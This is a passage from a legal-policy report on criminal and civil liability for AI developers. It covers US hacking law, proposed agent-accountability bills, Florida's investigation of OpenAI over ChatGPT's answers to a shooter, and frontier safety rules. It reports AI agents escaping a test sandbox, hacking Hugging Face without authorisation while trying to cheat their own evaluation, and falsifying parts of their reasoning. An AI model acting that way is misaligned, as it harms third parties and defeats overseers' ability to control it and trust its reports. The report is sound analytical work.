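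However, no employee did those things, and the Act requires that a person intended to do them. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

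Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, disagreed, arguing that only the first company to suffer such an incident can say it didn't know what its agents might do, and that after several incidents another one is "at a minimum knowing". There have been several. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) lists agents' attacks on an Australian government website and attempts on two US federal agencies, and notes that OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties. But Kajunju's argument doesn't establish knowledge in the criminal sense. A developer who has read about these incidents knows that agents sometimes break into computers, but isn't practically certain that a particular test will end that way. The history is good evidence of recklessness, but the Act requires intent for unauthorised access.

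The Act does grade some offences by fault. Section 1030(a)(5), which covers damage to computers, has three levels:

| What the prosecution must prove | Usual maximum sentence for a first offence |
|---|---|
| The person knowingly sent code or commands and intentionally caused damage | 10 years |
| The person intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and recklessly caused damage | 5 years |
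| The person intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and caused damage and loss, even without being reckless about the damage | 1 year |

The two higher maximums apply only if the harm was serious enough, for example if it cost victims at least $5,000 in a year, injured someone or affected ten or more computers. Otherwise the maximum is one year. If the hacker intentionally caused damage and, in doing so, knowingly or recklessly caused a death, the maximum is life.

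This scale grades a person's fault for the damage, on the assumption that they deliberately broke in or attacked. Someone who recklessly releases software that breaks into a system may therefore not be committing a crime, even though it is a crime to break into the same system intentionally and damage it by accident. This gap mattered little when software broke into computers only if a person told it to.

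Victims can also sue under the Act if they have lost at least $5,000, but they have the same difficulty proving intent. Hugging Face didn't sue, and worked with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe thinks this was rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Prosecutors can bring charges even if the victim doesn't sue, but a lawsuit might have led a court to decide how the Act applies to agents. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has since sued OpenAI under California's computer access and unfair competition laws, and OpenAI is contesting the case.

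### The senators' operator offence

The AI Agent Accountability Act would set different rules for operators, who run AI agents, and developers, who build them. According to a summary by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the existing hacking law would cover an operator who knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". An operator could therefore be liable without having decided to break into a computer.

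"Knowingly" excludes few people, since hardly anyone runs an agent by accident. "Recklessly" matters more, but it is hard to apply to an agent because the law does not recognise an AI system as having a state of mind. The sensible reading is that the operator must be reckless. Hawley described the plan that way in a newspaper article two days before the announcement, writing that users would be liable if they "deploy the agents in a reckless way" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). A court could instead ask whether the agent's behaviour would have been reckless in a human, but that would make a careful operator guilty because of what a machine did.

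On the sensible reading, the operator offence matches the recklessness level of the ladder. If the bill also adopted the existing Act's penalties for reckless damage, an operator could face up to five years in prison.

Operators would include ordinary businesses that buy an agent and give it access to their systems, as well as frontier developers testing their own models. Dickinson Wright points out that a major AI provider's contracts now make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms can decide who pays damages, but they can't transfer criminal guilt. A business that signed them would be guilty only if its own conduct met the test, and the provider could still be guilty as a developer.

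### The developer offence and "reason to know"

A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place when it "knew, or had reason to know" that its agent could hack. This is a lower degree of fault than the operator offence requires. In American civil law, a person has reason to know a fact if they have information from which a reasonable person would infer it, even if they didn't infer it themselves. The test of whether the safeguards were reasonable is also objective. A developer could therefore commit the crime through negligence, without ever noticing a danger.

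Hawley's earlier article described an offence that would be harder to prove, because it covered companies that know their agents are capable of crime and fail to create reasonable safeguards. Adding "reason to know" extends the offence to developers who should have realised their agents were capable of crime but did not.

For frontier developers the change hardly matters, because they test their models' hacking ability and usually publish the results. OpenAI was measuring this ability when the agents escaped. Knowing that a model can hack is not blameworthy in itself, since a responsible developer finds this out before release. Any prosecution of a frontier developer would depend on its safeguards, and the bill apparently does not require the company to have known that they were inadequate. So although the offence contains the word "knew", it does not seem to require a knowing breach.

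If the final text keeps this wording, the bill would be harsher on negligence than Italy's article, which punishes it only if it is gross. Under the bill, a failure to provide reasonable safeguards could be ordinary negligence. The same test would also apply to both damages and criminal liability, leaving prosecutors to decide which lapses deserve punishment. Requiring a gross departure from reasonable care for a criminal conviction would solve this, as would requiring proof that the developer had seen the risk.

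Both offences seem to depend on a hacking incident. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describes penalties for developers whose agents "are found responsible for committing hacking incidents". A developer who ran the same unsafe test without causing a hacking incident would probably escape punishment. But the US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences, so a court might be able to halt a dangerous project early.

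### Whom prosecutors could charge, and whether the bill will pass

The senators have emphasised different defendants, though neither has singled out engineers. Hawley talks mostly about "corporations", but he also told the hearing that responsibility belongs to "the people who made it". Murphy wants the bill to force "the heads of big AI companies" to develop AI responsibly or go to prison.

Murphy's threat of prison is credible only if the final text names individuals or clearly allows them to be charged, which depends on how it defines "developer" and "operator". The existing hacking law applies to "whoever" commits the offence, which covers both people and companies. If the new offences did the same, a prosecutor could charge an engineer who built or ran an agent, as well as an executive who personally refused to pay for safeguards. If "developer" meant only the company, a prosecutor would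 need another way to charge an individual. One is to prove that an executive deliberately helped the company commit the crime, which is hard when the crime is negligence. Another is the rule in *Dotterweich* and *Park*, under which senior officers can be guilty without having known of a violation, but courts have mainly used it for laws on food, drugs and the environment.

The bill is not law. When Dickinson Wright reviewed it on 9 November, there was still no federal statute on liability for AI agents. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

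The new Congress may be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. That is fewer than the 60 votes normally needed to end debate on a bill, and far fewer than the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Donald Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new AI law as uncertain because of this divided government. A Republican sponsor might help, since many Republicans disagree with Hawley.

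### Competition with China

At the September hearing, most of the other Republicans were more worried about falling behind China than about liability. Senator Rick Scott said that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that the United States must stay competitive in AI, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Senator Joni Ernst acknowledged people's fears about AI but said the country must continue to innovate. The White House preferred a voluntary safety commitment, which Trump called "morally binding" and the heads of AI companies had signed the day before.

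RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, argues that heavy liability would discourage American companies from developing AI while they compete with Chinese developers who would not face the same penalties. The piece also argues that the guilt belongs to whoever commits the crime. It compares punishing an AI company for hacking to punishing a carmaker because robbers escaped in one of its cars.

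The car comparison fits a case where a criminal tells an AI agent to hack a bank, but no criminal directed the Hugging Face intrusion. The intrusion was more like a driverless car leaving its maker's test track and crashing into someone's house.

The argument about China is harder to dismiss. Safeguards cost money and take time, and a vaguely defined crime may lead companies to take more precautions than the danger justifies or to cancel useful tests. An American law would also do little about foreign models, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar hacking abilities soon.

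But unsafe testing can also slow a company down. After the intrusion, OpenAI paused some of its training and moved staff to security work, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. If safeguards would have prevented the intrusion, they might have saved more time than they took. The effect on competition depends on what the law requires. A duty to run monitors that a company already owns would probably be a small burden, but a duty to guarantee that no agent ever escapes could stop the research.

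### Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence

Slabe avoids the problem of finding a guilty person by making the company liable if its precautions were inadequate. The proposal follows section 199 of Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which came into force in September 2025. Under that section, if an employee or another person associated with a large organisation commits fraud intending to benefit it, the organisation is guilty too, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud or could not reasonably have been expected to have any. The penalty is an unlimited fine.

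For AI, Slabe would have the prosecution prove two things:

- The conduct of an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by law. Nobody would need to show that the system knew or intended anything.
- The defendant developed and deployed the system, which would cover internal tests like OpenAI's.

The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe calls this "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed". The company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate, whereas under the senators' bill prosecutors would normally have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were inadequate. If British rules applied to Slabe's offence, the company would have to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not.

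Reversing the burden matters most when the evidence is unclear or missing. OpenAI knows why it left its monitors off and who decided to restart the tests, while outsiders can learn this only from the company. A lost record ordinarily makes the prosecution harder, but under the reversed burden it damages the defence, which gives a company a reason to keep good records and let staff write down their safety decisions. A written warning that managers ignored would still hurt the company.

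Reversing the burden of proof is controversial because the prosecution must normally prove guilt, and the company's fault is the main issue at trial. American law sometimes allows it. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let New York require a murder defendant to prove a partial defence of extreme emotional disturbance. Reversing the burden is also easier to justify for a company, which cannot go to prison, than for an individual.

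Slabe's proposed offence goes further than the British law it copies. Section 199 requires a person to have committed fraud, including proof of that person's dishonesty, but Slabe replaces the fraud with harm caused by a machine. British companies also have government guidance on what counts as reasonable fraud prevention, while AI developers would have to work out the equivalent themselves. His American precedent is also somewhat weak because it requires a wilful failure. It is the federal crime of failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, to which TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024.

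OpenAI would have had a real but uncertain defence to a charge over the Hugging Face intrusion. It could point to a tested sandbox, previously unknown flaws and the repairs it made in early July. The prosecution would point to the monitors that OpenAI had but did not switch on, and to its decision to let the June run continue. Slabe says such a trial should happen in public, because no court can currently hear the evidence. A court would first have to decide whether the harm passed the legal threshold, for which Slabe gives no figure. The agents took limited data and injured nobody, so a threshold that covered only disasters would have excluded the intrusion.

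Slabe suggests that, besides fining a convicted company, courts could order it to withdraw a model or withhold a capability, and could put it on probation while it builds a supervised compliance programme. He expects few convictions but hopes the threat of conviction will change how companies behave. British banking offers some evidence on whether such threats work.

The lack of any penalty for individuals is a little surprising, because as a policy adviser in Australia Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences, under which company officers can get up to 25 years in prison for negligence. His AI offence would punish the organisation when no single person is clearly to blame. A legislature would need a separate offence to punish an executive who knowingly overruled a safety team.

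### Counting an AI's conduct as the company's

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would change the rules on corporate guilt instead of creating a new crime. As Slabe describes the proposal, the law should treat an AI system's conduct as a company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. Courts could then hold the company liable for existing crimes, including hacking, much as they do when an employee breaks the law.

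The Hugging Face case seems well suited to this idea, as Ohm's exercise with the word "employee" suggests. Some of the agents called the attack unauthorised in their written reasoning. But the idea is difficult to apply because OpenAI had lost control of the agents by the time they attacked, and they were trying to cheat on OpenAI's own test, which would have given the company misleading results. Misleading results are hard to call a benefit, though courts have often interpreted "benefit" generously when an employee commits the crime.

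Slabe also objects that Diamantis would have courts infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which can be difficult and expensive to prove. The agents' written reasoning might make this easier, but it is not a confession in the ordinary sense. In about 7% of the transcripts they checked, Wijk and colleagues found small parts that agents had falsified. Even they had only six days and depended on OpenAI for access.

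Slabe also objects that the company's precautions would not affect its guilt. If an agent's hacking counts as the company's hacking, a developer with excellent safeguards is as guilty as one with none. A judge could consider the difference when setting the fine, but the conviction would no longer depend on human fault. This is a serious defect for anyone who wants penalties to rise with fault.

### Strict civil liability

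Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, would rather make developers pay compensation than convict them. In Slabe's summary, Weil compares frontier AI development to keeping a wild animal and would apply the same rule to both. The owner of an escaped tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. Under that rule, OpenAI would have owed Hugging Face compensation for any damage, regardless of what monitors it used or whether the flaws were unknown.

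This approach removes two of the main obstacles to punishing unsafe deployment, because courts would not need to define reasonable safeguards or work out what each employee knew. A company would gain nothing by avoiding written warnings. It would have a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including those no regulator has thought of.

But it would not reach every case. Hugging Face did not sue, and a rule that makes lawsuits easier to win has little effect on a victim who prefers to cooperate. A company also cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest harms. Slabe argues that damages only move money between two parties and do not condemn what the company did. He is sympathetic to Weil's rule where the aim is compensation, but he would not make strict liability a serious crime. In his view,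 convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction carries and deter useful work.

Ohm offered Congress a narrower version, with strict liability only for deaths and serious physical injuries linked to an AI cyberattack. For other losses, he suggested a specific right for victims to sue developers and deployers under the federal hacking law. Other bills also rely on civil liability. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products so that people harmed by them could bring product liability claims, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

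Civil and criminal liability can coexist, as they do for drunk drivers. Strict civil liability would compensate victims of accidents that nobody could have prevented, while a criminal offence could be reserved for reckless or knowing conduct. But the senators' developer offence would criminalise negligence that civil damages could already address.

If the model escaped from the unsealed test environment and hacked another company, the senators' developer offence could cover the engineer who knew, the one who suspected and the one who signed out of habit, but only if "developer" includes individual employees. The operator offence would probably cover only the first two, and the careful engineer should not be liable under either offence. Slabe's offence would not apply to any of the four engineers, but their employer would have to prove that its precautions were reasonable even though one engineer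 could defeat them with a false signature.

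## Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

Florida prosecutors are investigating whether OpenAI is criminally responsible for a mass shooting because its chatbot, ChatGPT, answered the accused gunman's questions. Unlike the Hugging Face intrusion, which no human committed, this case has a human suspect, and the difficulty is finding anyone at OpenAI who shares his guilt. The investigation began in April 2026, and by early December the state had not announced charges against the company or any of its employees.

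### The shooting and the chat records

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Police shot and arrested Phoenix Ikner, a student there, who faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. His trial is due to begin on 8 June 2027, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*.

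News4JAX (2026) reported that Ikner had exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT over more than a year, some of them about his personal struggles. According to Central Florida Public Media's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026), he asked shortly before the attack when the last school shooting had been and how many victims it took to get media coverage. He also asked when the student union, where the shooting took place, would be busiest.

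The Florida Attorney General's Office later quoted some of the replies in a civil suit (*Complaint*, 2026). ChatGPT told Ikner that a shooting with fewer victims could still get national coverage if, for example, it happened at a major college. It named Friday evenings as a busy time at the union, and minutes before the attack it explained how to operate the handgun he allegedly used. None of the quoted replies urged him to shoot anyone.

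### The investigation and the civil suit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a first inquiry into OpenAI on 9 April 2026, mainly over harm to children (WUSF, *Florida AG James Uthmeier launches probe into OpenAI*, 2026). He announced the criminal investigation on 21 April. He said that if a person had been at the other end of the screen, "we would be charging them with murder". He also admitted that he was entering "uncharted territory" (Los Angeles Times, *Florida's attorney general launches criminal probe into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*).

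The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and on reporting crimes to the police. It also requested charts of the company's managers and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. The full list of requests, in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), does not include emails, test results or risk assessments. The documents would therefore show who was responsible for what, but not necessarily what those people knew.

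OpenAI denied responsibility. Its spokeswoman said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available across the internet and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". After the shooting, the company found an account it believed was Ikner's and passed the information to the police, according to WTXL's *Florida attorney general opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooting chats*. Uthmeier later expanded the investigation to include the killing of two University of South Florida students in April 2026, because the suspect had also sent ChatGPT questions.

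On 1 June the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The claims include negligence, unfair trade practices, public nuisance and product liability (Rohrer, *Florida sues OpenAI, citing FSU shooting*, 2026). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On 28 September Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI developing new models until an outside body has approved its safeguards. In mid-November Digital Policy Alert (2026) still listed both the suit and the request as undecided.

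The state has accused OpenAI of almost every degree of fault. In its complaint, it calls the launch "careless", says that the company knew ChatGPT was dangerous, and accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct". In its September motion, it calls the company "grossly negligent", according to The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), an article on a conservative news site. A civil claimant can make all these accusations at once and needs to prove them only on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal prosecutor has to choose a charge and prove its mental element beyond reasonable doubt.

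Other states have also brought civil suits against OpenAI. By mid-November, at least eight had sued over ChatGPT, and California had sued over the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### Aiding and counselling a crime

Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime may be a principal, as guilty as the person who commits it. The help can be slight. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) illustrates the similar English rule with a husband who hears that someone intends to kill his wife and replies "oh goody", which would be enough encouragement to make him guilty of her murder.

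Krook also discusses a British case in which a chatbot went further than ChatGPT apparently did. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion on the Replika app that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and it replied that this was "very wise". The judge found that such encouragement was part of the reason Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow, but did not focus on Replika's liability. Krook thinks a human who wrote those messages would probably have been guilty, but a chatbot cannot be.

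Florida's prosecutors would therefore have to argue that the help Ikner received was something people at OpenAI did, such as designing ChatGPT or releasing it without better safeguards. Those decisions affected every user and were probably made before he asked about shootings. They might still count as help, but whoever made them must also have had the required state of mind.

Florida's standard jury instruction on principals requires a conscious intent that the crime be committed. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting to happen, or had heard of Ikner before it did. Uthmeier has said he is considering treating the company as the defendant. That would not solve the problem of proving intent, because even if a court combined what different employees knew, it could not turn that knowledge into an intention that none of them had.

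Two lawyers, Ramsden and Loring (2026), suggest in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* that the developer could also be liable if it knew that criminal use was likely or consciously ignored clear risks. Consciously ignoring clear risks is recklessness, which doesn't normally make someone a principal to murder and would better fit Florida's lesser offences of culpable negligence. Negligence is "culpable" in Florida if it is gross and flagrant and shows utter disregard for others' safety.

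| Possible charge | State of mind | Maximum sentence for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree murder, as a principal | Intended the killing to take place | Death or life in prison |
| Manslaughter by culpable negligence | Knew, or should have known, that their conduct was likely to cause death or great bodily injury | 15 years |
| Exposing someone to injury through culpable negligence | Showed the same disregard for safety, even if nobody was hurt | 60 days |

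Florida law therefore already has a rough scale of fault and a minor endangerment offence. But Uthmeier has talked publicly about murder, the hardest of the three offences to prove.

### Knowing that some users plan violence

OpenAI says more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. With so many users, its managers can be practically certain that a few are planning something violent. A telephone company can be equally certain that a few of its customers are, but nobody regards it as an accomplice to their crimes.

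The US Supreme Court has twice rejected similar arguments in civil cases. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), it held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack in Istanbul merely by knowing that the Islamic State used their platforms and doing too little to stop it. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers were aiding illegal sales by dealers. The makers knew that such dealers existed but had not singled them out for help. These decisions don't bind Florida's courts on the meaning of Florida's criminal law, but they show that judges are reluctant to treat general awareness of wrongdoing as complicity.

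A prosecutor could reply that Twitter treated the terrorists' posts like anyone else's, whereas ChatGPT wrote a new answer to each of Ikner's questions. The products did differ in this way, but the difference matters less in deciding what people at OpenAI knew, unless someone there saw the conversation or an automated system alerted them to it.

Knowledge of one dangerous user would be much stronger evidence. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), OpenAI banned a user's account months before that person carried out a mass shooting in British Columbia. An employee who reads a user's plans and decides not to call the police may be consciously disregarding the risk of a murder, even without intending one. However, that attack took place in February 2026, ten months after the Florida shooting, so it is weak evidence of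 what OpenAI knew in April 2025.

### The gunman's own choice

OpenAI's supporters argue that the gunman alone is responsible. Jill Schiefelbein, an AI strategist who teaches at the University of South Florida, told Central Florida Public Media that she would not blame a carmaker if a driver used its car to commit manslaughter.

The legal force of this argument depends on the charge. For a crime defined by its result, such as manslaughter, the prosecution must show that the defendant caused the death, and another person's free and deliberate act often breaks the chain of causation. An accomplice doesn't need to have caused the crime in this sense, because the law on aiding punishes people for helping someone who chose to commit a crime. Ikner's decision to shoot would therefore not be a defence to the murder theory, but it would be a serious obstacle to a manslaughter charge.

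The shooter's intervening act might not defeat a prosecution, because American courts often ask whether such an act was foreseeable. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their 15-year-old son killed four pupils at his school. They had bought him the gun, and hours before the shooting the school had shown them his drawing of a gun and a bleeding body. OpenAI's servers held thousands of Ikner's messages, but apparently nobody at the company read them before the attack. The Crumbleys could foresee what their son might do, while OpenAI's managers could foresee only that some user might do something similar.

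Prosecutors pursuing manslaughter would also have to show that ChatGPT's answers caused the deaths. They did not if Ikner could have found the same facts with a search engine and would have attacked anyway. The complaint's best counterargument is that a chatbot combines scattered facts for one person, but that argument would need evidence that combining them changed what Ikner did.

### Free speech and the chatbot's answers

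OpenAI could also argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined to treat chatbot output as protected speech at that early stage of the case.

If ChatGPT's output is speech, the Constitution generally protects facts about guns, past shootings and busy times on campus, even though a criminal might use them. It gives much less protection to speech intended to help with a particular crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to assist criminals. OpenAI would not concede this, so the free speech question also depends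 on intent, which is missing here.

Prosecutors could try to avoid the problem by accusing OpenAI of failing to monitor users or report threats. Ramsden and Loring point out that courts have been wary of duties that require pervasive monitoring. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who expects any criminal case to be difficult, asked how far people want AI tools to monitor them for signs that they might be planning a crime. OpenAI does sometimes report users, and it alerted the FBI to a Florida man who had described violent plans against a former partner, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*. The alert is evidence of care, but it also shows that the company can detect some threats and act on them.

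### Records that would show conscious disregard

The public evidence so far supports an allegation of carelessness at most. Much of the complaint's account of the shooting comes from a lawsuit by a victim's widow, and much of its account of Altman comes from press reports. To prove recklessness, prosecutors would need OpenAI's records from before 17 April 2025.

Ramsden and Loring suggest a civil case in New Mexico as a model. The jury found Meta liable after seeing evidence that the company knew of specific harm to children, received repeated warnings, kept the design choices responsible for the harm and misled the public about safety. Equivalent evidence against OpenAI might begin with a test in which ChatGPT helped a pretend gunman plan an attack over a long conversation. The test alone would show only that the testers were doing their job. The evidence would be much more serious if a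 named manager had read the result, rejected a workable safeguard because it would delay a release, and then approved the release. Evidence that a reviewer had opened and dismissed an automated alert about Ikner's messages would be stronger still.

The complaint alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. This would matter in a criminal case only if prosecutors could connect one of those choices to a warning he had seen. The lack of any record that he saw such a warning would help the defence, unless prosecutors could prove wilful blindness.

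Later failures are easier to punish because earlier ones served as warnings. When the two University of South Florida students died, OpenAI had known for about a year that police were investigating a user it had identified as a suspected mass murderer. According to the complaint, a Mother Jones journalist who pretended to be planning a mass shooting still got advice on rifles in May 2026. If managers had considered this weakness after the first shooting and chosen not to fix it, the students' deaths could support a charge that the first shooting could not.

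### New penalties for companies

On 8 September 2026, less than five months after opening the criminal investigation, Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies. *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) describes them as applying when a company's chatbot "engages in" crimes, while WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) describes them as applying when its AI products "aid or abet crimes". Neither summary gives the amount of the penalties or specifies how much the company must have known. If the chatbot's conduct alone were enough, this would be strict liability. If the law also required recklessness, prosecutors would still need the kind of internal records they need now, but would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the crime.

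The federal GUARD Act, another of Senator Hawley's bills, is more limited. It would ban AI companions for minors and punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to commit self-harm or violence. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April, according to Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). As introduced in October 2025, its criminal provisions required the defendant to know of the danger or recklessly disregard it, and set a fine of up to $100,000 for each offence. The bill grades fault sensibly, but a single fine of that size would be negligible for OpenAI. The bill also would not have covered Ikner's conversations, because he was 20 and ChatGPT answered his questions without soliciting violence.

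Uthmeier's request for a new offence suggests that he doubts existing law is sufficient. It doesn't prove that existing law is insufficient, since legislatures often pass specific laws against conduct that is already criminal, to remove doubt or raise the penalty. But the senators behind the federal hacking bill also concluded that they needed a new offence, and in both cases existing law requires an intention that AI developers rarely have. A new Florida law could not apply to the 2025 shooting, because the US constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. It would also have to pass the Florida House, which let a broader AI bill fail earlier in 2026, preferring to leave the subject to Congress.

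If the model escaped through the unsealed connection and hacked another company on its own, Florida's rule on aiding a crime would not apply to any of the four versions of the engineer, because no human would have committed a crime for the engineer to aid. If an outside criminal used the connection to direct the attack, even the engineer who knew about it would probably not be a principal unless they intended to help.

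## Safety rules for frontier developers and what counts as basic practice

California, New York and the European Union have written safety rules for frontier developers, but none carries a prison sentence. The rules still matter to the debate about criminal liability because they are the most detailed public account of what a careful developer does, and a developer can knowingly skip a step of basic practice only if the steps have been defined.

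### The rules in California, New York and the European Union

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 and called it the first law of its kind in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

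A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework explains how the company tests for and reduces "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that one incident involving its model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether it is following its framework.

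SB 53 does not say which tests a framework must include or what results are good enough. Each company writes its own rules, and the law requires it to follow them. The penalty section, *California § 22757.15* (2025), applies only to large developers and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. The state's attorney general does not generally have to prove fault, although the law excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

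New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so its duties do not yet apply. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that legislators brought it closer to California's SB 53. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". If that objection is fair against a law that only imposes fines, it is much stronger against one that imposes prison. The amended Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also lets the state's financial regulator write detailed rules, so New York could have a more specific standard than California.

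The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries this risk. Article 55 requires these providers to test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The article is worded broadly, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail. Companies that sign the code promise, for example, to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, but those that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must show it another way.

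Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission must find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, whereas fault mostly doesn't matter in California. However, the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a test like OpenAI's.

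Developers' own frameworks are the most specific of these documents and the easiest to change. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the current version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can rewrite it at any time. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the safety accord the companies' heads signed in September is also voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors.

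The maximum fines for New York in the table come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| Rules | Main duties | Who owes them | Maximum penalty | Penalty for individual staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents, make no false safety statements | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | None |
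| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the model, report incidents | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |
| A developer's own framework | Whatever the company has promised | The company | None in itself, though SB 53 penalises a breach | Dismissal |

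### Prison in the federal bills

Congress is considering several bills on frontier AI, and at least one has included a prison sentence. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require large developers to follow a published framework and hire outside auditors, with civil penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

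The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would allow prison sentences only for violations of emergency orders. In such an order, the commerce secretary could require a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anyone who wilfully violated the order, or wilfully directed someone else to, could face up to 10 years in prison. The order would bind anyone who knew of it and helped the company defy it, so it could apply to an engineer as well as a chief executive.

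This offence is very clear, because the order must name the company and the model, describe the restrictions and give a timetable for complying. A defendant could not claim to have misunderstood what good practice required. A defendant also could not argue in the enforcement proceedings that a final order was mistaken, because the company would have to challenge the order separately in a federal court in Washington. But the government can issue an order only after it has noticed the danger. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no order was in place because no official knew about the test.

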